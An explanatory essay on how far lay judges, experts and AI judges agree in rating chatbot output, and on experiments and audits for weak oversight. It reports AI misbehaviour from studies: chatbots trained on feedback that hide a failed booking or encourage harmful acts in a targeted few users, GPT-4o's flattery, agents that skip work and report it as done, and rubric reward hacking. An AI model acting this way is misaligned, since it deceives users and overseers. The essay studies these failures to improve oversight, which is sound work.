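Meta tested training on users' approval in a live product. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on an answer. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, giving this prediction a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to them. Users gave the 0.1 version 9.7% more hearts than the control version, which had a weight of 0, and gave the 0.3 version 28% more.

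Both versions earned more hearts but scored lower on safety, and helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts increased. The chatbot's tone became more "positive and bubbly", and when Han and colleagues pushed the training too far, it kept ending with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

This is some of the best evidence that training on users' approval can widen the gap between users and trained judges. The helpfulness score was based on choices made by paid annotators, but they were experts in Meta's guidelines rather than in medicine or law. The scores came from reward models rather than new human ratings. Helpfulness may also have fallen simply because the model was being trained for another goal.

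Very few users give hearts, and only about one message in a thousand gets one, so a 28% increase is roughly one extra heart for every 3,600 messages. Users also seldom reward a refusal, and the reward model learned to give some appropriate refusals lower scores.

A small group of users can strongly affect a chatbot's behavior if the chatbot can recognize them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated users. In one scenario, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and users tended to give bad ratings when told about the error. The chatbot learned to say that it had made the booking, or to discourage the user from travelling. Lang and colleagues' software agent has the same incentive to hide a failed installation.

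In another scenario, some users wanted encouragement for things like drug abuse or violence. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them while giving everyone else sensible advice. An average over all users would hardly show the problem, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed it. Using an AI judge to remove bad conversations from the training data helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

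The simulated users were language models, and Williams and colleagues designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The study shows what a chatbot can learn from users like these, but not how common they are among real users.

### The GPT-4o update

The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 is the best-known example from a deployed system. The update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, combined a reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks with fresher data and changes to how the model used its memory of each user. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, suspects that the click reward outweighed the other objectives because reinforcement learning favours whichever objective is easiest to improve.

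The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, which covered chat and subjects such as mathematics and coding. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Experienced designers of the model's behaviour, who tested the update in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", were uneasy about it, but OpenAI overrode them.

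The release began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Lambert reproduces a conversation in which a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the model replied that they were "stepping into something very big". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

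Before the launch, OpenAI compared users who tried the new model with a control group who kept the old one. But the trial measured whether users liked the model, and flattery can make users like a model more, so a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

To find out whether the clicks caused the flattery, OpenAI would have needed to train a version of the update without the clicks, and it hasn't published such a comparison. Meta's experiment with hearts is better evidence of causation because its versions differed only in the weight given to users' approval.

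A single episode also can't show how often expert unease predicts trouble. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, but it doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. If they were uneasy about most updates, their unease about this one was not much of a warning. The episode does show that users may approve a model that its developer has to withdraw within days. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over concerns like the testers' even when user trials look good.

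### Winning a public vote

Developers also compete for lay approval on public leaderboards. In April 2025 Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, which put it in second place. According to Lambert, the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for Arena's voters and that gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The version Meta released had a more ordinary tone and placed far down the leaderboard when Arena later ranked it. Arena changed its policies in response.

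Part of the complaint was that people mistook one model's score for another's. The two rankings are also useful evidence about tuning, because similar models with different response styles got very different results from the same kind of voters. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, since the versions may have differed in other ways. The rankings also don't show that the voters were wrong, which would take expert ratings of both versions or questions with known answers.

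Lambert defends some tuning for style, on the view that voters who reward good presentation are rewarding a real part of an answer's quality. A clear definition followed by a numbered list can be more useful than a solid block of prose with the same facts. Many people attribute the earlier Llama 3's good standing on Arena to its succinct, clever answers.

Training a model to present its answers better can still weaken its other abilities. Qwen's developers, who make a Chinese family of models, reported in 2023 that preference training improved human ratings but lowered scores on benchmarks with answer keys. Later projects such as Tülu 3 improved chat, mathematics and coding together, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Olmo 3's developers did have to choose, and they released a version that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning instead of the versions that AI judges rated highest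 for chat.

### Work that looks finished

Similar problems may affect the longer tasks that people now give to AI agents. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that AIs are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing good work, especially when the work is hard to check. His evidence comes mostly from using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects.

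For example, he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce the experiments in a research paper and test some further ideas. It often skipped substantial parts without reporting it. On large tasks, its reports typically listed everything it had done, sometimes with checkmarks, and left out or played down the rest. When he asked directly whether it had completed all the instructions, it usually answered immediately that it had not.

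Greenblatt also had other AIs review the work. They handled simple cases but sometimes accepted a misleading report even after he told them to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs that cheated could look better to a reviewer while achieving less. He suspects training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded this behaviour, but he can't see how Anthropic trained the models.

Greenblatt is an expert judge of this kind of work, and he often thought a project was going well but later found that it wasn't. If experts and lay judges had both rated the work when it arrived, they might have agreed that it was good. An expert needs both knowledge and time to check the work, and the evaluators who had three minutes for a long passage also needed more time.

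Greenblatt says many employees of AI companies disagree with him and think current systems are well aligned, and that Anthropic's reports on these two models gave a much better impression than his experience did. He accepts that his unusually hard and unsupervised tasks explain part of the difference, and expects fewer problems in ordinary software work where a person closely supervises the model. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less but is less capable on loosely defined tasks. He gives about a 70% chance that the problem will shrink greatly within a year on tasks like his, and about 45% that it will almost disappear, but he expects it to persist where even experts often disagree about the result.

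Greenblatt gives examples but doesn't measure how fast either apparent or real quality is improving. To test his claim, researchers could have experts rate work from several generations of models twice, once after a quick look and again after checking it thoroughly. If he is right, the first rating will rise faster than the second.

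## Experiments that help lay judges see what experts see

Lay judges may change their verdicts when they learn something new, so researchers can record their verdicts, give them some help, and ask again. If the gap with the experts closes, missing knowledge probably caused it. If the gap stays open, differences in taste, aims or convention are a more likely cause. But people can also change their verdicts without learning anything, so researchers need to know what the help did.

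### Looking at the same paintings for weeks

The simplest way to help lay judges is to let them look again. People often like things more just from seeing them repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. If this effect fully explained expert taste, art critics would only be praising what they had seen most often.

James Cutting (2003) paired each of 66 Impressionist pictures with another by the same artist that was similar in style and subject. He and an assistant counted how often each picture appeared in Cornell University's library books. Adults tended to prefer the more widely published picture in a pair, but children didn't. The adults in the first study recognized fewer than 3% of the pictures, so they weren't just choosing pictures they recognized.

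Cutting then tried to reverse the preference. Over 21 lectures of a perception course, he showed students the pictures for about two seconds each, without comment. The less published picture in each pair appeared four times and the more published one once. Afterwards, 116 students chose the more published picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% in an earlier group who hadn't seen the slides. Cutting argued that a few extra glimpses wouldn't have changed the choices of people who judged only quality.

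This is a fair inference, but the pictures in each pair were so alike that they may have differed little in quality. Familiarity could easily decide a choice between two Monets of the same railway station but matter much less in a choice between a Monet and a bad painting.

In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment comparing Thomas Kinkade, a popular American artist whom critics despise, with the respected Victorian painter John Everett Millais. One critic called Kinkade's work a "kitsch crime against aesthetics". According to *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students were shown paintings by both men, some of them more often than others, over seven weeks of classes, and then rated 60 images on a 10-point scale. The more often they had seen Kinkade's work, the less they liked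 it. Their ratings of Millais didn't change significantly, although one of the researchers says in the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* that they rose.

The students moved toward the critics' view of Kinkade just by looking. Meskin suggests they gradually noticed garish colors and hackneyed imagery they had missed at first. If so, critics who dislike Kinkade are seeing something in the paintings that other people can learn to see.

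Boredom could also explain the result. Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect* cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which liking rose with repeated exposure and then fell. If Kinkade's pictures are easier to take in, students may have tired of them sooner without noticing any flaws. In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, Cutting objects that one painter can't represent all bad art, and that a proper test needs at least two bad artists and two good ones from the same period.

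Choosing those artists is hard. Meskin and colleagues considered using the painter Armen Eloyan as another bad artist in a follow-up, but dropped him because they came to like his paintings. If researchers leave out every supposedly bad artist whose work improves with exposure, they are bound to find that bad art doesn't improve.

Neither familiarity nor quality alone explains both experiments. If familiarity simply increased liking, more exposure should have helped Kinkade. A few extra slides also shouldn't have changed the Impressionist choices if people responded only to quality. Cutting accepts that quality probably matters but says he doesn't know how to measure it. Asking the students what they had come to dislike would have helped separate boredom from insight. A developer could run the same experiment with chatbot prose by having lay judges read a few dozen stories by one model and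 then asking what, if anything, had begun to annoy them.

### A model between lay judges and experts

Sandwiching is a way to test help for lay judges on tasks where experts can check the result. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) explains that the name comes from the model's ability, which lies between that of the people supervising it and that of the experts.

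In an experiment on skin disease, a researcher would start with a model that diagnoses rashes better than lay people but worse than dermatologists. Lay people would then supervise the model with the aid being tested, such as a second model that criticizes the first. Dermatologists would take part only at the end, to grade the results. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures success by how close lay supervision comes to what expert supervision would achieve. In the paper, a user who may lack software expertise guides a model in writing a product's requirements, and an expert who took no part in the writing evaluates the document.

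Researchers run these experiments to prepare for a time when models know more than any expert. They can test whether an aid helps lay judges now, while experts can still check the answers.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran the first test in 2022. People discussed difficult questions with a language model before answering them. Some questions came from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and others came from QuALITY, which asks about stories that were too long to read in the five minutes allowed. The researchers used known answers in place of expert judgments. People with the model did better than either people or the model alone, which suggested that lay judges could use a model's knowledge while catching some of its mistakes.

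### Answer what you know and defer on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suggest a less encouraging explanation for part of that success. People may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answer to the others. If $k$ is the share of questions a person knows, and the model is right about a share $m$ of all questions, whether or not the person knows them, this strategy gives an accuracy of

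$$k + (1-k)\,m$$

Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and the model gets 70% right. If the person accepts the model's answers on the questions they don't know, together they score 79%. The person alone, guessing among four options when unsure, would score about 48%. The pair does better than either one alone, even though the person never examined the model's arguments or found an error in them.

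The advantage over the model alone is $k(1-m)$, or 9 percentage points in this example. It falls to 1.5 points if the model's accuracy rises to 95%, or if the questions get harder and the person knows only 5% of the answers. When the person knows none of the answers, all of the model's mistakes get through, and people most need a method of oversight for questions like these.

Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of this strategy in Bowman's transcripts. In 399 attempts at MMLU questions, people who ended up right took an average of 4.5 conversation turns, while those who ended up wrong took 5.6. Participants did best when they asked the model nothing. The same pattern appeared when Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model.

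People also talk longer when a question is hard, so the pattern doesn't show that the conversations were useless. Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy probably contributed to the result. The strategy can't explain the improvement on QuALITY, where nobody could have known the answers in advance and people were no less accurate after longer conversations. There, people could at least check parts of what the model told them against the story.

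In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions and let them consult GPT-3.5. The people were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. Others who also read the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

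The main experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants stated how confident they were in each of two answers and then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning. They knew that the model was usually right, but not always. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and half of them also received six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. Finally, they gave a final judgment.

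GPT-4 answered about 75% of the questions correctly. Participants with the guidance answered about 73% correctly, and those without it about 74%. Each participant did roughly 16 hours of research, but neither group scored higher than it would have by copying GPT-4's answers.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. When they found nothing against an answer, many took that as a sign that it was correct. One participant, who had struggled with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

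Some increase in confidence is reasonable, because an answer that survives a search is more likely to be right. But suppose a search would expose half of the wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. Someone who began 75% sure of every answer should then reject the exposed answers and become about 86% sure of the rest. Their average confidence in the wrong answers would fall from 75% to about 43%. In the experiment it rose, so people either read too much into what they found or researched questions on which the available evidence was unusually misleading. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because GPT-4 was wrong about only 12 questions.

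The research was somewhat informative, since people moved less toward GPT-4's answers when those answers were wrong. The guidance was also mediocre. When GPT-4 had made a mistake, experts judged only 39% of its suggested questions likely to lead a lay person toward the truth. Better guidance or easier topics might have worked.

Even so, the experiment shows how an expert-lay gap can close for the wrong reason. Before seeing GPT-4's answers, participants leaned only slightly toward the correct ones. By the end, they agreed with the experts about three-quarters of the time, as they would have if they had learned only GPT-4's answers. They had less knowledge to rely on than the physicians in the dermatology study, whose accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong.

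### Showing the evidence without the verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested which parts of an AI's help inform people and which merely persuade them. In this Google DeepMind study, crowdworkers checked the accuracy of sentences from 1,918 of Gemini's answers. More careful human raters had supplied the correct labels. An AI fact-checker matched those labels 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a single crowdworker.

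The fact-checker was much weaker on 280 sentences where its confidence was low. It judged 60.5% of these correctly, while the majority vote of unaided crowdworkers was correct on 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

They then showed different groups of crowdworkers different parts of the fact-checker's output. One group saw only its search results and the passages it quoted from websites. On the uncertain sentences, this evidence helped when the AI's verdict was right, with the group scoring 79.3% compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the group scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

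People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at 86%. But they did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Unlike the first group, who only had material to think about for themselves, they had learned what the AI thought. The written explanations in the dermatology study had a similar effect on lay participants.

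The benefit of showing evidence didn't last. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of crowdworkers, unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the full output, with its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate. The study's best overall accuracy, 91.3%, came from combining the AI with people who saw the evidence, but those people came after the first unaided group and had had more chance to practise. Combining the AI with later, unaided crowdworkers gave 90.3%, so practice may account for much of the improvement.

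Written critiques can also show lay judges what an expert might notice, but the evidence about them is thinner. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 study of CriticGPT, an OpenAI model for finding faults in other models' work. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A critique usually combines evidence with a verdict, since pointing to a fault also implies that the answer is bad. Researchers could test the two parts separately by giving some lay judges only the passage from a medical textbook about steroid cream and fungal infections, and others a critique that labels answer A dangerous.

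### Hearing both sides

A lay judge who hears only one critic has to decide whether to trust it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged debates on little-known scientific and technological developments. The topics included mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, with three turns of at most 100 words each. Each judge chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. About half began with a false belief about the general topic.

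| Type of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the first improvement was statistically significant. The percentages in that row would fit a group of 92 people, with 15 more right after the debate than before. With that many people, the margin of error around 57.6% includes 50%, so the debate clearly improved people's accuracy but may have left them little better than guessing. The group also started lower than the others, so it had more room to improve. Its final score was 9 points higher than that of people who heard only one model, but with groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

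Combining judges' answers helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy here, unlike in the legal and surgical questions. Across the main debate and discussion groups, people who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges.

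Other experiments had mixed results. Human judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. In the study by Jain and colleagues, showing people the fact-checker's case for each side neither helped nor harmed them, and they may have ignored it. Carro and colleagues summarize earlier work in which debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but had no consistent advantage over answering directly when the debaters had no such extra information.

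The comparison with a single model also makes debate look more useful than it might be in practice. The single model argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would have scored 50%. Real chatbots usually argue for the answer they settled on, and are usually right. Claude Sonnet 4 got about 85% of the same kind of questions right before reading any debate, so people would have done much better to ask it and believe its answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which an oversight method had beaten simply believing the model.

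Debate is meant for cases in which copying a trusted model doesn't help because the question is whether to trust it. But training models to win debates can also reward them for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 experiment in which training on debates reduced reward hacking, and another in which it improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to manipulate the AI judge. These methods still seem experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

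### Telling an informed judge from a persuaded one

A lay judge who rejects a bad answer after reading a critique may have understood the fault or simply believed the critic. Because the verdict is the same in both cases, researchers can tell them apart only if they know exactly what is wrong with each answer.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides material for such tests. It contains long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects. Experts confirmed that some solutions were correct and marked or described the errors in others. Models made some of these errors while answering hard questions, and models or experts planted others. Experts annotated more than 2,000 sentences in the surgery questions alone.

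The collection separates judging whether a solution contains a mistake from identifying the mistake, two tasks that most oversight experiments combine. Recchia and colleagues used the tasks to test AI models, but lay judges could do them too. One set of programming examples is particularly suitable because it contains arguments with the right conclusion about whether a program works but the wrong reason for it. A judge who accepts such an argument has reached the right verdict without understanding the program.

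An experiment could first have lay judges assess correct and flawed solutions without help. The researchers would then attach a critique to every solution. Critiques of flawed solutions would describe the real error, while critiques of correct solutions would allege an error that wasn't there, in the same tone and at the same length. The table shows two invented outcomes.

| | Flawed solutions rejected | Correct solutions rejected | Difference |
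|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Critiques persuade | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Critiques inform | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

Both times, the critiques lead judges to reject twice as many flawed solutions. A researcher who tested only flawed solutions, or used only accurate critiques, would think that the judges had learned equally well in both cases. The false critiques show that the persuaded judges were no better than before at telling good solutions from bad ones.

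Judges should also have to point to the sentence that contains the error and explain it in their own words. Since they could copy that explanation from the critique, the best check is to have them assess a new case without help. A judge who understands why steroid cream is a bad treatment for ringworm should be able to spot the same mistake in an answer about athlete's foot, which is also a fungal infection. Carro and colleagues did something similar by asking about a related point after a debate, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

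Planted errors may be easier to find than the ones a model learns to hide in training, so lay judges who pass this test could still fail with a heavily optimized chatbot. Failing the test would be more informative, because lay judges who can't use an accurate critique of an obvious error are unlikely to cope with a subtle error.

The test also helps explain disagreement that persists. If lay judges still prefer answer A after reading the warning about steroid cream, they may not have understood it, so a researcher should first ask them what the cream would do to a fungal infection. Those who answer correctly and still choose A may care more about reassurance than dermatologists do, or they may doubt that the rash is a fungal infection, and the researcher can ask them which.

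## How the gap could be used to find weak oversight

Questioning judges one by one is slow, so a developer could first use the expert-lay gap to screen for topics where lay judges may be missing something. Nobody seems to have published a complete procedure for doing this with human judges. The audit below combines a statistical method for getting more information from a few expert ratings, the experiments on lay judges, and recent work comparing weak and strong AI judges during training.

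### An audit, step by step

1. Sort the chatbot's recent outputs by task type, such as medical questions or email drafts, and draw a random sample of each.
2. Have lay judges rate the whole sample and experts rate a random part of it. Both groups answer the same question, and neither knows which model wrote the output.
3. Show some judges the same outputs again a few days later to measure noise.
4. Estimate the gap for each task type, with a margin of error.
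5. Where the gap is large, test for its cause.
6. Change the judges, the question or the training, and repeat the audit on fresh outputs.

Each output needs more than one expert, because experts in other fields disagree with each other just as psychiatrists do. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), three meteorologists labeled the same 100 claims from weather reports as supported, refuted or neutral. Any two of them agreed on only 46% to 57% of the claims, though they gave opposite labels to no more than 14%. An AI judge's labels matched one meteorologist's 63% of the time and another's 37%.

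The repeats in step 3 catch careless judges better than a comparison with experts does. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a careless judge as someone who tosses a coin and a careful judge as someone who chooses as a random member of the public would. If 70% of the public prefers answer A, two careful judges agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), not much more than the 50% for two coin-tossers. The paper proposes checking instead whether each judge gives the same answer when a question is repeated. That would expose a contractor who clicks at random, but not one who mistakes ringworm for eczema every time.

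### Stretching two hundred expert ratings

Lay ratings are plentiful but may be biased, while expert ratings are scarce. In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference for this kind of problem. They designed it for machine predictions, but lay ratings can play the same part. The method estimates what experts would say about all the outputs:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (E_j - L_j)$$

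The first term is the average of all $N$ lay ratings. The second is the average difference between the expert and lay ratings on the $n$ outputs that both groups rated, which is the expert-lay gap with its sign reversed.

In an invented example, lay judges approve 80% of 10,000 answers to medical questions. Physicians also rate 200 of those answers, chosen at random. On these 200, lay judges approve 79% and physicians 65%. The estimate of physicians' approval for all 10,000 is 80 + (65 − 79), or 66%.

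The margin of error depends on how often the two groups differ on the same answer. Suppose lay judges approved 36 answers that physicians rejected, and physicians approved 8 that lay judges rejected. The difference $E - L$ then has a variance of 44/200 − 0.14², or about 0.20, and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.20}{200}} \approx 0.032$$

The 95% interval runs from about 60% to 72%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 physician ratings, so another 10,000 lay ratings would hardly narrow the interval.

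The lay ratings added little here. The physicians' 200 ratings alone would have given 65%, with a standard error of 3.4 points instead of 3.2. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for when the method is more precise than the small expert sample alone. If that sample is a small share of the total, the covariance of the two sets of ratings has to exceed half the variance of the lay ratings. In the example, the covariance is 0.097, only slightly above half the variance, which is 0.083. If the groups agreed a little less, adding the lay ratings would make the estimate less precise.

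*PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing how much weight to give the lay ratings, and it is essentially never worse than using the expert ratings alone. The best weight in the example is about 0.57, which lowers the standard error to 2.9 points. Matching that precision with physician ratings alone would take about 264 of them, so the lay ratings save the developer about 64. The 10,000 lay ratings alone would have given 80% with a standard error of only 0.4 points, but that is about 14 points above the physicians' figure.

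Song and colleagues list conditions that an audit could easily break. The outputs that experts rate must come from the same population as the rest. If lay judges pass experts only the answers they found difficult, the correction will be wrong for the others. A developer also can't reuse last month's correction on a retrained chatbot, because the outputs have changed. And an AI judge that replaces the lay judges must not be trained on the same 200 expert ratings, or the margin of error will look smaller than it is.

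### Which task type stands out

The same invented developer audits two other task types, with 200 shared ratings for each.

| Task type | Lay approval, all outputs | Lay approval, shared 200 | Expert approval, shared 200 | Estimated expert approval, all outputs | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 80% | 79% | 65% | 66% | 14 (8 to 20) |
| Email drafts | 85% | 84% | 81% | 82% | 3 (−3 to 9) |
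| Spreadsheet formulas | 74% | 75% | 71% | 70% | 4 (−2 to 10) |

Going by lay approval, the developer would have focused on spreadsheets, which scored lowest. The gap between expert and lay judges is a reason to focus on medical questions instead, because it is 10 points wider there than for spreadsheets (95% interval 1.5 to 18.5).

That is a reason to investigate medical questions, but not yet evidence of weak oversight. Each task type has its own experts, and physicians may be stricter than editors. The developer can remove the effect of strictness by having both groups compare pairs of answers. Gaps can also appear by chance when a developer screens many task types. With 50 types and no real gaps, two or three would still have a 95% interval that excludes zero, so the developer should confirm any large gap on a new sample.

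### From a gap to its cause

The five possible causes of a gap call for different tests and different responses.

| Cause | Test | Sign of this cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Repeat the ratings | Judges contradict themselves about as often as they contradict the other group | Collect more ratings of each output |
| Different aims | Ask both groups the same narrow question | The gap closes | Score accuracy and tone separately |
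| Professional convention or status | Hide labels, and put the same advice in everyday and professional wording | Experts' verdicts change with the wording | Correct the experts' instructions and keep the lay judges |
| Unequal exposure | Have lay judges read many outputs by the same model | Lay ratings move toward the experts' | Use judges who know the model's habits |
| Errors that lay judges can't see | Reveal the error, with false alarms as a control | Lay judges reject flawed answers but not sound ones | Use experts, or give lay judges the evidence |

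The table starts with the tests that take the fewest resources, and a developer may not have to run the last ones. Replacing the lay judges makes sense mainly for the last cause.

Most gaps will have several causes. Suppose the 14-point gap on medical questions shrinks to 10 points when both groups answer only whether the advice is safe to follow, and to 3 when lay judges also learn about the errors. Then about half of the gap, 7 points, came from errors the lay judges hadn't seen. The split is approximate because the causes can overlap, and running the tests in another order might divide the 14 points differently.

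Narrow questions can settle disputes, but they can also hide faults. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to satisfy lists of criteria for medical answers, then had three leading AI models compare its answers with those of the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained model on 86% of questions when they applied the criteria, but preferred the untrained model on 78% when they compared the answers without the criteria. About 90% of the weight in the criteria was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and far less concise. An audit therefore needs an open question about overall quality as well as the narrow ones.

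### A gap that grows during training

A constant gap may only mean that physicians are stricter, but strictness alone can't explain a gap that grows. Add a constant $c$ to the rating model for the difference in strictness, and let $s_t$ be the average surface appeal of the outputs at checkpoint $t$, a saved version of the model from partway through training. The change in the gap since the start is then

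$$\text{gap}_t - \text{gap}_0 = (b_L - b_E)(s_t - s_0)$$

Subtracting the gap before training from the gap after it removes any constant difference in how the two groups score, leaving only their different responses to what training changed. If lay judges scored medical answers 4 points higher than physicians did before training and 14 points higher afterward, training has pushed the answers toward something that lay judges reward more than physicians do.

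A growing gap could still be a matter of taste, because it would also grow if the chatbot became chattier and physicians disliked the tone. Looking at each group's scores separately helps with interpreting the gap. If lay approval rises while physicians find more factual errors, the developer has a strong reason to stop. If both scores rise but the lay score rises faster, the chatbot is probably improving by less than the lay judges think.

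Mahmoud and colleagues measured this kind of change using AI judges in place of both groups. They trained some models with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and others with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and counted how many the panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
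|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

The strong judge also made mistakes, but its error rate didn't rise, and the models trained with it kept improving on a separate medical test. The medical model trained with the weak judge peaked on that test at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the scores the weak judge gave kept rising throughout. The panel was an imperfect standard because its members matched human experts only about as well as the experts matched one another. Each setup also had only one training run.

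Such a decline is easy to miss. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that developers usually watch the reward and the distance from the original model, and both can look normal while quality falls. It says developers often skip a separate quality check or run it only on the final version. Regular audits would also show how often expert unease is a false alarm, which the GPT-4o episode alone could not show.

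Measuring a change in the gap takes more ratings than measuring the gap once. With 200 shared ratings at each of two checkpoints, the margin of error around the change is about nine points, and narrowing it to four points takes about 1,000 ratings at each. Using the same questions at both checkpoints would also help reduce the error. Experts should rate the old and new answers mixed together, so that a gradual change in their standards isn't mistaken for a change in the chatbot.

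Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal that needs no judges. They had the model write answers while it could see the criteria, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without them. This measure closely tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and stopped improving at about the same time as they did. A developer could use it to decide when to bring in expert judges.

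### Sending the right outputs to experts

Once an audit has found a weak area, the developer can send that work to better judges. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, tested the idea with four simulated judges, each reliable in a different part of a task. They added a reliability factor $\beta$ to the usual formula for choices:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r_A-r_B)}}$$

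A judge with a $\beta$ of 0 chooses at random, and one with a high $\beta$ nearly always picks the better option. Giving each comparison to the most reliable judge for it, instead of a randomly chosen one, raised a simulated walking robot's average reward from 259 to 890. The average also rose on a pole-balancing task, from 396 to 756, but those results varied so much between runs that the improvement is less certain.

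In this experiment, the training program was given the identity of the most reliable judge. A real developer would have to find out which judge is most reliable, and an audit could show this for each type of task. The simulated judges also made only random errors. None consistently preferred the worse option, as lay judges might in the case of the rash, so the experiment may understate the benefit of choosing the right judge.

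Adjusting the formula can also help, even with the same judges. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts it for how closely a judge's choices are expected to match their real preferences. In a test where judges were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods.

Within a task type, disagreement among cheap judges can show which items deserve an expert's time. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six AI models label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions, using an early draft of the experts' guidelines. They scored the disagreement on each remark as

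$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 6}$$

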